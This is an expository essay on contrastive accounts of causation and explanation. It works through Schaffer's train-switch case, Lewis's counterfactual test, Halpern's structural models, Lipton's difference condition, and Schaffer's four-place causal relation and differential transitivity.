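# Contrastive causal explanation: what a causal claim compares, and how Schaffer's and Halpern's accounts differ

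## The comparison inside a causal claim

A contrastive account of causation is a theory on which anyone who says that one thing caused another is comparing what happened with something that might have happened instead. Philosophers call that alternative the contrast. Jonathan Schaffer, in *Causal Contextualism*, illustrates the need for one with a train switch that has three settings. At "broken" it sends the train down a broken track to disaster. At "local" it sends the train slowly to the station, and at "express" it sends the train there fast. Someone sets it to local, and the passengers arrive, slowly. Did setting the switch to local cause them to arrive? (To arrive at all, that is, and not to arrive slowly.)

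Someone who expected a derailment has reason to say yes, while someone who expected the express has reason to say no, since the passengers would have reached the station either way. The two can still agree on every fact about the train, the track and the switch.

The question concerns one train on one day, so it asks for an actual cause, which is a cause of a particular event. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, contrasts the general claim that smoking causes lung cancer with the claim that David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused the cancer he got last year. The general claim can be true and the claim about David false, if his cancer came from something else. Everything below is about actual causes.

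Many philosophers also separate causing from explaining. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003), Donald Davidson held that causation relates two events however anyone describes them, while explanation relates events only under a description. Suppose John is tense and says "hello" too loudly. For Davidson, the "hello" and the loud "hello" are one event, and John's tension caused it. But his tension explains that event only when someone describes it as loud. A follower of Davidson could treat the train the same way. The arrival and the slow arrival are one event, the setting of the switch caused it, and any wavering is about explanation. The strength of that reply depends on whether people who say "caused" in ordinary talk are reporting causation or giving explanations, which philosophers still dispute.

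### Lewis's dependence test

The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known modern account of this comparison. *Causation* (Lewis 1973) starts from David Hume's remark that a cause is such that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Lewis defines causal dependence for two events, c and e, that both happened: e depends causally on c if and only if e would not have occurred had c not occurred. This is counterfactual dependence, which lawyers know as the but-for test.

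The test needs some account of when a statement about what would have happened is true. Lewis gave one in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have gone. "If c had not occurred, e would not have occurred" is true when some world that lacks both c and e is closer to the actual world than any world that lacks c but still has e. Closeness means overall similarity, and Lewis offered no formula for it. Sameness of particular facts counts, and so does obedience to the actual laws of nature, and if the laws are deterministic the two conflict: a world that first differs from ours at noon must break a law somewhere around noon, or else it would have differed all along. Lewis let a small breach of law, a "small miracle", pay for a long stretch of perfect match. So the closest world usually shares the actual past until just before the cause, departs from it by a small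 miracle, and then runs on under the ordinary laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) has the example of Gretta, who cracks an egg at eight o'clock, fries it and eats it. In the closest world where she does not crack it, she does not eat it either. A world where the fried egg turns up in the pan anyway, with the shell in the bin and Gretta remembering that she cracked it, would need a separate miracle for each of those traces. (Adam Elga has disputed this last step, arguing that a single small miracle could do the job.)

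Applied to the train, the test is whether the passengers would have arrived if nobody had set the switch to local. The answer depends on whether the switch is at broken or at express in the closest such world, and Schaffer's description of the case does not settle which. If the switch had stood at broken all morning, a miracle that stopped the operator's hand would leave it there, and the train would crash. If the operator was already sliding the switch through its settings, a miracle that let it slip one notch too far might leave it at express. Lewis expected trouble of this general kind. He wrote that the vagueness of similarity "does infect causation", and he thought a correct analysis had to admit this.

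Lewis's paper also defines a kind of dependence that avoids the choice. It holds between whole families of alternatives, such as the possible readings of a barometer and the possible pressures of the air. The reading depends on the pressure if each pressure would have brought its own reading. In the same way, how the passengers fare depends on how the switch stands, because a broken switch would have brought a crash, the local setting a slow arrival, and the express setting a fast one. The difficulty arises when Lewis turns to single events and reduces each family to two members, the event and its absence. The absence of "set to local" covers both the broken switch and the express setting, which would have had very different results.

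### Structural models

Structural models represent all the alternatives and what would follow from each. They came into philosophy from economics, statistics and computer science. A model begins with variables, which stand for features of the situation and can take different values. In *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, Jenn McDonald lists two formal requirements on variables. The values of a variable must exclude one another and together cover every possibility, so that the variable always has exactly one value.

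Next come the equations, which fix the values of some variables from the values of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The knob, the gas level and the flame each run from 0 (off) to 3 (high), the meat from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done), and the remaining variables are 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
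- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

Four of these variables (the connection, the knob, the igniter, and whether the meat is on) have no equation of their own. Their values come from outside the model, and a choice of values for all four is called a context, which is unrelated to the context of a conversation. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the equations give a gas level of 3, a flame of 3 and well-done meat.

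An intervention sets a variable to a value, overriding that variable's own equation and leaving the others in place. Setting the flame to low means replacing the equation for Flame with Flame = 1. The meat then comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3, because changing the flame does not affect the gas. Unlike equations in ordinary algebra, these can therefore be read in only one direction. McDonald notes that an equation gives information about what happens after an intervention on the variables on its right-hand side, but not after an intervention on the variable on its left.

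The train needs very little of this machinery. Let $S$ be the setting of the switch, with 0 for broken, 1 for local and 2 for express. Let $A$ be what becomes of the passengers, with 0 for a derailment, 1 for a slow arrival and 2 for a fast one. Let $U$, a variable from outside the model, stand for whatever leads the operator to choose a setting. The equations are

$$S = U, \qquad A = S,$$

and in the actual context $U = 1$. Hence $S = 1$ and $A = 1$: the switch is at local and the passengers arrive slowly. "The passengers arrive" is not itself a value of $A$. It is the statement that $A$ is 1 or 2.

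To find the outcome under each setting of $S$, we replace the equation $S = U$ with that setting and solve the equations again. Halpern writes the result for $S = 0$ as $[S \leftarrow 0](A = 0)$, which means "if $S$ were set to 0, $A$ would be 0".

| Intervention | Result | What happens | Do the passengers arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S \leftarrow 0$ (broken) | $A = 0$ | derailment | no |
| $S \leftarrow 1$ (local, as in fact) | $A = 1$ | slow arrival | yes |
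| $S \leftarrow 2$ (express) | $A = 2$ | fast arrival | yes |

The table gives every relevant fact about the case, but it doesn't settle the original question, because there is more than one way to run a but-for test on it. Halpern's version requires only that *some* other value of the cause would have removed the effect. The broken setting would have, so the local setting counts as a cause of the arrival. A stricter reading comes from the philosopher Briggs's logic for conditionals about interventions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. In that logic, "if $S$ had not been 1" covers both remaining settings, and what follows the "if" must hold under *both*. "If the switch had not been at local, the passengers would not have arrived" is then false, because they would have arrived on the express track. "They would have arrived all the same" is also false, because they would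 not have arrived on the broken track. Lewis's version uses whichever setting is closest. Briggs's logic doesn't rank settings by closeness, so a flame at 2 is no nearer to an actual flame of 3 than a flame at 1 is.

These readings can give different answers only because Schaffer's switch has a third setting. In another railway example, due to Ned Hall, an engineer sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and the two tracks rejoin further on. The only alternative also brings the train to its destination, so on every version of the but-for test, flipping the switch did not cause the arrival. In Schaffer's case, the answer depends partly on which settings the modeler includes. If the modeler leaves the express out of the range of $S$ because no express runs that day, the local setting caused the arrival on every version of the test. If the modeler leaves out the broken track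 instead, the local setting did not cause the arrival on any version.

### Preemption and overdetermination

Even where the cause has a single clear alternative, counterfactual dependence does not always pick out the causes. One kind of trouble is preemption, in which a cause cuts off or outruns a backup that would otherwise have brought about the same effect. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Billy lets Suzy have the first chance to throw a rock at a window. If she throws, he will not; if she does not, he will, and his rock will break the glass. Suzy throws and the window breaks. Write $ST$ for Suzy's throw, $BT$ for Billy's and $W$ for the breaking, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

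$$ST = 1, \qquad BT = 1 - ST, \qquad W = \max(BT, ST).$$

The last equation gives $W = 1$ if either of them throws. If $ST$ is set to 0, $BT$ becomes 1, so $W$ is still 1. Whether the window breaks therefore does not depend on Suzy's throw, yet nearly everyone judges that her throw broke it.

In overdetermination, two causes are both at work and each alone would have been enough to produce the effect. Suppose Billy and Suzy both throw, and their rocks hit the window at the same instant. Each child throws whatever the other does, so $BT$ and $ST$ are both 1, and changing either one to 0 leaves $W$ at 1. By the but-for test, then, neither throw is a cause. Lewis was not much troubled by such cases because he thought people have no clear judgement about them for a theory to match. Other writers count each throw as a cause, or at least as part of one.

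Preemption troubled Lewis more, and he had already replied to it in the 1973 paper. He held that c is a cause of e when a chain of dependences leads from one to the other, even if e does not depend directly on c. In the first story, Suzy's rock in mid-flight depends on her throw, and the breaking depends on the rock in mid-flight, because by then Billy has given up his turn. But suppose Billy also throws, with perfect aim, a moment after Suzy. Her rock breaks the window and his passes through the empty frame. If her rock were removed at any point in its flight, his would break the window instead, so there is no such chain, even though Suzy just as clearly broke the window. Halpern's remedy is to hold fixed some of what actually happened, such as the fact that Billy's rock hit nothing, while changing what Suzy does.

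That remedy changes the comparison. The plain but-for test compares the actual situation with one in which Suzy doesn't throw and Billy breaks the window. Halpern's test compares it with one in which Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock, for whatever reason, still hits nothing. The contrast world is the whole alternative situation in such a comparison. In the rock example, the alternative to throwing is clearly not throwing, and the difficulty is deciding what else should be true in the contrast world. In the train example, it is already unclear which setting of the switch the contrast world should have. Schaffer deals with this by writing the alternatives into the causal relation itself. Halpern searches the model for an alternative that removes the effect, then ranks the alternatives by how normal they are. In both accounts, whether something counts as a cause depends on what it is compared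 with and who chooses the comparison.

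## "Why this rather than that?": contrast in explanation

Someone who expected Schaffer's train to derail would ask why the passengers arrived rather than crashing. Someone who expected the express would ask why they arrived slowly rather than fast. The position of the switch answers both questions, the first because it was not set to "broken" and the second because it was not set to "express". Philosophers studied such questions for some time before they made contrasts part of the causal relation itself, and one of their starting points was emphasis.

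In 1977 Fred Dretske pointed out that stressing a different word can change what a sentence compares. *Stress and Semantic Interpretation* (1982) includes one of his examples. If George advised Susan to STEAL the bicycle, the alternative was getting it some other way, such as buying it. If he advised her to steal the BICYCLE, the alternative was stealing something else. One of these sentences can be true while the other is false. If Susan had already decided to steal something and George only helped her choose what, he advised her to steal the BICYCLE but never advised her to STEAL it.

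Stress has the same effect on "caused". Suppose Susan stole a bicycle and the police arrested her. Her STEALING the bicycle caused the arrest, since she would not have been arrested for buying it. It would be odd to say that her stealing the BICYCLE caused the arrest, because that suggests the police would not have arrested her for stealing something else, such as a scooter. Dretske thought the causes themselves differ in such cases, so that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mary's KISSING John and Mary's kissing JOHN are different causes on his view. This is a much finer division than Davidson's, which counted a "hello" and a loud "hello" as one event.

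Alan Garfinkel observed that a single "why" can express several questions. Vesterinen (2024) retells Garfinkel's story of the bank robber Willie Sutton, whom a priest tried to reform in prison. When the priest asked him why he robbed banks, Sutton replied, "that's where the money is". The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than living honestly. Sutton told him why he robbed banks rather than, say, grocery stores, which his reply explains very well.

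Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, turned this observation into a theory. An explanation is an answer to a why-question, and a why-question has three parts:

$$Q = \langle P_k, X, R \rangle.$$

$P_k$ is the topic, the fact that the questioner asks about. $X$ is the contrast class, a set of propositions containing the topic and its alternatives. $R$ is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of reason the questioner wants. In the question "Why is this conductor warped?", the topic is that this conductor is warped. The alternative may be that it kept its shape, or that a different conductor warped instead. Depending on the relevance relation, the questioner may want to know the events that led up to the warping, such as moisture condensing in a switch, the standing conditions, such as a strong magnetic field, or the function that the warping serves in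 the power station. The wording of the question does not specify the contrast class or the relevance relation, so both depend on the context of the conversation.

An answer then has the form "$P_k$, in contrast to the rest of $X$, because $A$". Its quality depends partly on how probable $A$ is and partly on how far $A$ favours the topic over the alternatives. An answer can favour the topic even while making it less probable. Van Fraassen imagines a thousand alternatives. At first ten of them, including the topic, have a probability of 0.099 each, and the others have about 0.00001 each. Given $A$, the topic has a probability of 0.090 and every other alternative has about 0.00001. The topic is slightly less probable than before, but it no longer has any close rival. (Most of the probability must have moved to outcomes outside the contrast class, since the new figures add up to only about 0.1.)

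Much depends on $R$ in this theory. When someone wants a cause, the theory narrows the answer only to the event's causes, and every event has an enormous number of them.

### What the answer must cite

Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. The history of a car crash includes the icy road, the bald tire and the drunk driver, but also the birth of the driver's grandmother. Asking "Why P rather than Q?" instead of "Why P?" narrows the request to information about P's causal history that would not also have applied to Q's, had Q happened instead.

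Lewis asks why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington. His answer is that Monash University, in Melbourne, invited him. If he had gone to Oxford instead, that invitation would presumably not have been a cause of his visit. His liking for good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains also helped bring him to Melbourne, but it would have done as much to bring him to Oxford, so it doesn't explain why he went to Melbourne rather than Oxford.

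In *Making a Difference*, Peter Lipton supposes that Oxford invited Lewis as well. The Monash invitation then clearly fails to explain why he went to Monash rather than to Oxford. It still meets Lewis's condition, though, because the Oxford invitation, not the Monash one, would have brought him to Oxford. Lewis might reply that the relevant cause is an invitation from somebody, not this particular letter. Lipton finds that this repair spoils the original case, in which only Monash invited him. If Lewis goes only where he is invited, a trip to Oxford would also have had an invitation in its history, even though Oxford in fact sent none. So on the repaired condition, the Monash invitation does not explain the contrast even in the original case.

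Lipton's own proposal compares two actual histories. Lavelle, Botterill and Lock (2012), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, quote the version he published in 1990 as "the Difference Condition". To explain why P rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P for which there is no "corresponding event in the history of not-Q". The condition refers to the history of not-Q because Q never happened and so has no actual history. In Lewis's case, not-Q is his staying away from Oxford. The letter from Monash explains his choice if Oxford sent no invitation, but not if it did, because an invitation from Oxford would be the corresponding event.

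| Does the Monash invitation explain why Lewis went to Monash rather than to Oxford? | Only Monash invites him | Both invite him |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judgement | yes | no |
| Lewis's condition | yes | yes |
| Lewis's condition, applied to kinds of cause | no | no |
| Lipton's difference condition | yes | no |

Lipton modeled the condition on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares a case where the effect occurs with a similar case where it does not and looks for what else differs. The condition therefore also works when P and Q could both have happened. The usual example is paresis, a paralysis that untreated syphilis occasionally causes. On Lipton's condition, Smith's syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones got paresis only if Jones did not have syphilis. Lewis's condition would accept the explanation even if both men had the disease, since Smith's syphilis would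 not have caused Jones's paresis if Jones had developed it.

Much depends on what "corresponding" means here, and Lipton admits that he has no definition of it. Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that absence does not help explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. Some contrasts also involve only one case. The mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, but there is no second thermometer whose history might lack a rise in temperature.

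For such cases, Lipton suggests comparing the actual situation with a merely possible one. When people ask why Smith rather than Jones got paresis, he thinks, they are often interested mainly in Smith, and want to know what would have been different about him if he had stayed healthy. This counterfactual runs backwards, from a later difference to an earlier one, and backward counterfactuals tend to be very vague. If Johnson had not won the race, for example, it is unclear what would have been different beforehand. Naming a contrast makes the question more definite by picking out one way for the effect not to happen (Johnson lost *to Christie*), which Garfinkel called a "limited negation". It also holds fixed whatever the two cases have in common. Suppose India has a famine after a drought, and its government has no food reserves. If someone asks why there is a famine this year rather than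 in other years, the answer is the drought, because India had no reserves in those years either. If someone asks why there is a famine in India rather than in other countries with the same drought, the answer is the lack of reserves.

Lewis's small miracles do not allow for this, because they leave the past as it was until just before the change. Lipton objects that Lewis's treatment of contrasts then fails too. If a last-minute miracle had sent Lewis to Oxford, he would still have written the same letters and booked the same tickets for Melbourne. Nothing in that history would show that his liking for good friends took him to Oxford and that the Monash invitation did not. Lewis could answer that his rule about the past applies only to what he called the "standard resolution" of vagueness, and that explanation needs a different one. He would then have to describe that resolution, and Lipton's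 idea of holding fixed what the two cases share is at least a start.

### Does "rather than" just mean "and not"?

Dennis Temple and John Carroll defended the view that "Why P rather than Q?" is only shorthand for two plain questions, "Why P?" and "Why not Q?" If they are right, there is no need for a special theory of contrasts. *Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers, 2011) reviews the dispute. The reduction seems to work for Smith and Jones. Smith got paresis because he had untreated syphilis, and Jones did not because he had none. Together, those two answers seem to fully answer the contrastive question.

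In Lipton's counterexample, his preference for contemporary plays explains why he went to see *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*. It may not explain why he went to see *Jumpers*, since it doesn't explain why he went out at all. If so, an answer to the contrastive question can fail to answer one of the two plain questions. Carroll replied that the preference does explain why Lipton went to *Jumpers*. Gijsbers finds this hard to believe, because a preference only ranks the options. Someone who hates contemporary plays but hates older ones even more also prefers contemporary plays, and it would be bizarre to explain their evening at *Jumpers* by that preference. On Gijsbers's diagnosis, "rather than *Candide*" lets the answerer assume that Lipton went to one of the two plays. The plain question doesn't allow this assumption, so it is harder to answer.

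How convincing this is depends on what counts as explaining. If any information about an event's causal history explains it, as Lewis held, then the preference does help to explain the trip to *Jumpers*, and Carroll is right about the example. But the reduction fails if Lewis is also right about chance events. A radon-222 atom has a 50% chance of decaying within the next 3.825 days. Suppose one does. Lewis thought we can explain why it decayed, since even a chance event has a causal history, but not why it decayed rather than not decaying, because the history would have been the same either way. On the reduction, "Why did it decay rather than not?" becomes "Why did it decay, and why did it not fail to decay?", which is just the plain question asked twice, so explaining why the atom decayed would answer both parts. Gijsbers can't use this argument, because he takes every plain "Why P?" to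 mean "Why P rather than not-P?"

Gijsbers explains the disagreement by distinguishing two uses of "rather than". In the theatre case, it introduces an alternative outcome of one situation. In the case of Smith and Jones, it compares two situations, each with its own alternatives, and the question calls for two explanations that use the same generalization. Carroll relied on examples of the Smith and Jones kind, where the question does split in two, and extended the result to cases where it doesn't. This seems the best account of why the reduction is attractive, though Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, describes a view on which the dispute is merely about language.

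### From explanations to causes

By the 1990s philosophers had written a good deal about emphasis in causal claims, following Dretske, and in why-questions, following van Fraassen. In *The Role of Contrast in Causal and Explanatory Claims*, Hitchcock (1996) noted with some amazement that the two literatures had almost nothing to do with each other. He offered a single account of both, based on a probabilistic theory of causation, in which causes change the probability of their effects.

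Such theories also need contrasts. Hitchcock's (1993) *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance* starts from the problem of disjunctive factors, which lump several different possibilities together. The train example shows the problem. With the switch at local, the passengers are certain to arrive. With the switch *not* at local, their chance of arriving is the chance that the operator would have chosen express over broken. If the operator would have chosen each half the time, the local setting raises the probability of arrival from 0.5 to 1, but that figure reflects the operator's habits more than the local track. The local setting raises the probability from 0 to 1 compared with the broken setting alone, and makes no difference compared with the express setting alone.

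Hitchcock's unified account relies on a relation called screening off. $C$ screens off $A$ from $B$ when, given $C$, the further information that $A$ makes no difference to the probability of $B$:

$$P(B \mid A \wedge C) = P(B \mid C).$$

Van Fraassen illustrates screening off with a university that admitted a smaller share of women than of men, although each department admitted the two at about the same rate. More women had applied to the departments that rejected most applicants. Suppose Janet applied in history and was rejected. Her applying in history screens off her being a woman from her rejection, because once we know which department she applied to, knowing that she is a woman hardly changes how likely she was to be rejected.

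The two subjects did not merge completely. In *Causes of causes*, Broadbent (2010) still complained that philosophers of causation had neglected the kind of difference-making that starts from the effect, which is familiar from contrastive explanation. But by then several of them had added contrasts to the causal relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three ways of doing so, where c is the cause, e is the effect, and C* and E* are their respective contrasts.

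| Where the contrast goes | Form | Source of the idea | Example from the train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect only | c causes e rather than E* | van Fraassen's work on explanation | The local setting caused a slow arrival rather than a fast one. |
| Cause only | c rather than C* causes e | Hitchcock's work on probabilistic causation | The local setting rather than the broken one caused the passengers to arrive. |
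| Both | c rather than C* causes e rather than E* | Schaffer | The local setting rather than the express caused a slow arrival rather than a fast one. |

Gijsbers argues that explanations, at least, need a contrast both in what is explained and in what explains it, and that the two contrasts have to match. Suppose someone asks why Adam rather than someone else ate the apple. A good answer is that Adam rather than someone else was hungry. Saying that he was hungry rather than full is a poor answer, since everyone else in the garden may have been hungry too. If causation itself involves contrasts for both the cause and the effect, as Schaffer argues, then any explanation that works by citing a cause will have both contrasts too.

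## Schaffer's account: a causal relation with four places

Schaffer argued for contrasts on both sides of the causal relation in a 2005 paper, *Contrastive Causation*. On his view, causation is a relation with four places:

$$c \text{ rather than } C^* \text{ causes } e \text{ rather than } E^*.$$

The cause c and the effect e are events that happened. $C^*$ is a set of alternatives to the cause, and $E^*$ is a set of alternatives to the effect. Neither set can be empty, and none of the events in them happened. Such a claim is true, roughly, if an event from $E^*$ would have occurred had an event from $C^*$ occurred. In symbols, let $R(c, C^*, e, E^*)$ stand for the four-place relation, let $O(X)$ mean that some event in the set $X$ occurs, and let the boxed arrow, which comes from Lewis, mean "if this had been so, that would have been so". Then, roughly,

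$$R(c, C^*, e, E^*) \iff O(C^*) \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} O(E^*).$$

In *A Defense of Causal Invariantism* (2015), Montminy and Russo reject the account but give the same rough condition with a single alternative on each side. Schaffer added "typically" when he restated the condition in 2010. The rough condition fails in cases such as preemption.

Under Schaffer's condition, we replace the cause with a named alternative, rather than only removing it as in the but-for test, and check whether a named alternative to the effect would result. This avoids a difficulty that Lewis (2000) raised in *Causation as Influence*. The smallest change that stops an event from occurring replaces it with an almost identical one. If Suzy had not made exactly the throw she did, she might have thrown slightly to the left, and the window would still have broken. Lewis thought that people instead imagine the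 throw removed from history entirely. The four-place view needs no general rule for choosing what to imagine. $C^*$ is Suzy keeping still if the speaker means that she threw rather than kept still, and a throw to the left if the speaker is interested in her aim. Schaffer (2011) argues in *Contrastive Causation in the Law* that courts already do something similar when they decide whether a breach of duty caused some damage by asking what would have happened if the defendant had acted lawfully.

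$C^*$ and $E^*$ are sets because a single "rather than" often covers several events. In the claim that Susan's stealing the bicycle rather than getting it honestly caused her arrest, "getting it honestly" includes buying, borrowing and renting it, and the police would not have arrested her for any of these. Likewise, a train can derail at many points along a broken track. If the speaker has only one alternative in mind, the set has one member. An empty set would leave nothing to compare the cause or the effect with.

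Sets also bring back a problem, because their members can have different effects. If $C^*$ contains both the broken and express settings of Schaffer's train switch, and $E^*$ contains derailing, then one member of $C^*$ leads to a derailment and the other does not. Northcott, who defends his own four-place view, holds in *Causation and contrast classes* (2008) that causation is well defined only in "uniform" cases, where either all members of $C^*$ are related in the right way to members of $E^*$ or none are. On his view, the claim about the switch is not well defined until the speaker says which setting is meant. That seems right, because a speaker who doesn't choose a setting hasn't said what the comparison is.

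Schaffer claims that causation is quaternary, a relation with four places, in which one event causes another only relative to given alternatives. Most philosophers think it is binary, a relation between just two events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares Schaffer's claim to one about motion. "The rock is moving" seems to be about the rock alone, but physicists found that things move only relative to a frame of reference. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the seat and in motion relative to the platform, and both are matters of fact. Similarly, people choose which four-place question to ask, but the answer to that question doesn't depend on them. Weber and De Bal (2015), in *Contrastive Causation in Genetics and in Physics*, also read Schaffer's 2005 thesis as a claim about an objective relation in the world. Whether ordinary causal sentences with only two places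 carry hidden contrasts is a separate question, and someone could accept the four-place relation while thinking that ordinary speakers are wrong about causation.

The relation needs a contrast for the cause as well as for the effect so that causal links can fit together in a chain. Suppose one domino knocks over a second, which knocks over a third. The second domino's fall is the effect in the first link and the cause in the next. If the relation had only three places, with contrasts just for effects, the fall would have an alternative (the domino staying upright) in the first link but none in the next, and the links would not fit together.

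### One switch, several claims

Setting the switch to local rather than broken caused the passengers to arrive rather than derail. This is true, because they would have derailed if the switch had been at broken. But setting it to local rather than express did not cause them to arrive rather than derail, since they would also have arrived on the express track. It did cause them to arrive slowly rather than fast. These are Schaffer's own verdicts, and there is one more combination to fill in:

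| Contrast for "local" | Contrast for the effect | Outcome with the other setting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| broken | arriving rather than derailing | derailment | true |
| express | arriving rather than derailing | fast arrival | false |
| express | arriving slowly rather than fast | fast arrival | true |
| broken | arriving slowly rather than fast | derailment | false |

Someone who expected a derailment and someone who expected the express can now both be right. The table also shows that a contrast for the cause is not enough, because when that contrast is the express, the claim is true with one contrast for the effect and false with another.

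Weber and De Bal find the same pattern in genetics. Guinea pigs with the gene pair BB or Bb are black, and those with bb are white. If a black guinea pig has BB, its having BB rather than bb caused it to be black, but its having BB rather than Bb did not. For a white guinea pig, you don't need to name a contrast, because either of the other gene pairs would have made it black. Their cattle example has three outcomes, like the train. Cattle with DD have legs of normal length, those with Dd have short legs, and those with dd are stillborn and badly deformed. A calf's having DD rather than Dd caused it to have normal legs rather than short ones, but did not cause it to be born alive, because a Dd calf would have lived too.

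A defender of the binary view can reply that ordinary tests for causation give an answer without contrasts. Suppose Pablo can paint his canvas blue, red or green, and he chooses blue. Contrastivists point out that choosing blue rather than red caused the canvas to be blue rather than red, but did not cause it to be blue rather than green. The defender can answer that if Pablo had not chosen blue, the canvas would not have been blue, so his choice caused it to be blue. This reply works for Pablo's canvas, because the canvas would not have been blue whether he had chosen red or green. It is weaker for the train, because the passengers would arrive under one of the two other settings but not under the other.

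### One event under several descriptions

Weber and De Bal list five paradoxes that the 2005 paper uses the four-place form to resolve:

- Absences: a gardener's failure to water the flowers seems to cause their death, although a failure to do something hardly looks like an event.
- Fragility: nobody can say exactly how different an event could have been while remaining the same event.
- Extensionality: a causal claim can seem true under one description of an event and false under another description of the same event.
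- Transitivity: a cause of a cause sometimes seems to be a cause of the final effect and sometimes does not.
- Selection: people say that the match caused the fire and do not say that the oxygen did, although the fire needed both.

Extensionality and fragility both concern how finely to divide events. Peter Achinstein illustrates extensionality with the death of Socrates, who drank hemlock at dusk. His drinking HEMLOCK at dusk caused his death. But it seems wrong to say that his drinking hemlock at DUSK caused his death, because that suggests he would have survived drinking it in the morning. The puzzle is how one sentence can be true and the other false when both describe the same drinking.

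Dretske answers that there were two causes, and Davidson answers that only explanation, not causation, varies with the description. Others, including Elizabeth Anscombe, think that "causes" works like "believes". Someone can believe that the evening star is bright without believing that Venus is bright, even though they are the same planet. Similarly, they think, swapping one description of a cause for another can change whether a causal sentence is true.

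Schaffer holds that there was only one drinking and that the stress selects the alternative to it. Stress on "hemlock" suggests that Socrates might have drunk wine at dusk instead, in which case he would have survived. Stress on "dusk" suggests that he might have drunk hemlock at dawn, in which case he would still have died. So the drinking caused him to die rather than survive when the contrast is drinking wine, but not when the contrast is drinking at dawn. (Drinking at dusk rather than dawn did affect when he died.) The effect can also have a contrast. John McEnroe was tense and served awkwardly. His being tense rather than relaxed caused him to serve awkwardly rather than smoothly, but did not cause him to serve rather than not serve. Schaffer's point is that there was only one serve, just as there was only one setting of the switch.

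Contrasts help with fragility in a similar way. The outlaw Ned Kelly would have died eventually even if nobody had hanged him. To count the hanging as a cause of his death, it seems we must say that a later death would have been a different event. But then we have to decide how much later is late enough, and Lewis thought there is no settled answer. With contrasts we don't need one, because the hanging rather than a pardon caused Kelly to die that day rather than years later, whether or not the two deaths would have been the same event.

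How much this counts in Schaffer's favour depends on whether one objects more to finely divided events or to extra places in the causal relation. W. V. Quine wanted to divide events very coarsely, by the region of space and time they occupy, because finer divisions multiply entities that are hard to tell apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that some finer divisions are perfectly clear, such as Jaegwon Kim's, which counts events as the same if they involve the same object, property and time. But Kim's rule doesn't obviously separate the two readings of the Socrates sentence, which involve the same man, drinking and dusk. Separating them with events alone seems to require Dretske's view, on which a change of stress is enough to change the cause. Two extra places in the causal relation are easier to accept than that, at least for anyone who thinks Socrates's drinking was a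 single event.

*Making a Contribution and Making a Difference* offers a rival explanation of this puzzle and the one about transitivity. It argues that philosophers have failed to distinguish two notions of a cause, a broad one that doesn't depend on what people find relevant and a narrower one that does. If so, the drinking is a cause of the death in the broad sense whichever words are stressed, and the stress affects only the narrower notion. This explains why people waver, but it leaves open what the narrower notion is. The narrower notion could be a four-place relation.

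### Is a cause of a cause a cause?

A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. "Taller than" is transitive, but "father of" is not. Lewis's 1973 theory made causation transitive by defining it in terms of chains of dependence. Broadbent mentions two reasons for wanting causation to be transitive. Some philosophers need chains to distinguish causes from redundant events that did nothing, and causal relations do seem to combine as transitive relations would.

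In a counterexample from the philosopher Michael McDermott, a terrorist is about to set off a bomb with his right forefinger when a dog bites the finger off. He presses the button with his left forefinger instead, and the bomb explodes. The bite caused him to press with his left forefinger, and pressing with his left forefinger caused the explosion, yet the bite doesn't seem to have caused the explosion.

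On Schaffer's diagnosis, the alternative to the middle event changes between the two links. The bite, rather than a bark, caused the man to press with his left finger *rather than his right*. His pressing with his left finger, *rather than walking away*, caused the bomb to explode rather than stay intact. If we hold the middle contrast constant, one of the links always fails:

| Alternative to pressing with the left finger | Did the bite, rather than a bark, cause him to press with the left finger instead of this? | Did pressing with the left finger, instead of this, cause the explosion? |
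|---|---|---|
| pressing with the right finger | yes | no |
| walking away | no | yes |

If the dog had barked, the man would have pressed with his right finger instead of walking away, and the bomb would have exploded.

Schaffer therefore replaces ordinary transitivity with a principle he calls differential transitivity. For any middle event $d$ with alternatives $D^*$,

$$\text{if } R(c, C^*, d, D^*) \text{ and } R(d, D^*, e, E^*), \text{ then } R(c, C^*, e, E^*).$$

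He claims that nobody will find a counterexample to this. He changes the story to show that the inference holds when the middle contrast stays the same. Now the dog was supposed to bite off the terrorist's head but only nipped off a finger. The nip rather than the larger bite caused him to press with his left finger rather than die. His pressing rather than dying caused the bomb to explode rather than stay intact. This time it seems right to say that the nip rather than the larger bite caused the explosion.

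Montminy and Russo object that Schaffer has changed the facts. They hold that "c causes e" has the same truth value in every conversation, and that it is true if at least one relevant alternative to c would have led to a significantly different outcome. The circumstances determine which alternatives are relevant. In the original story, it is far-fetched that a passing dog would bite off a man's head, so that alternative is not relevant and the bite did not cause the explosion. In the revised story, the dog could easily have done it, so the bite did cause the explosion. The changed facts explain the different answers, without any change in the speakers. Montminy and Russo make the same complaint about Northcott's case of an assassin whose shout of "Fire!" alerts the victim, who ducks and survives. Northcott gets different judgements about whether the shout caused the survival by adding details,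 such as a crowd that would have carried the victim out of range anyway.

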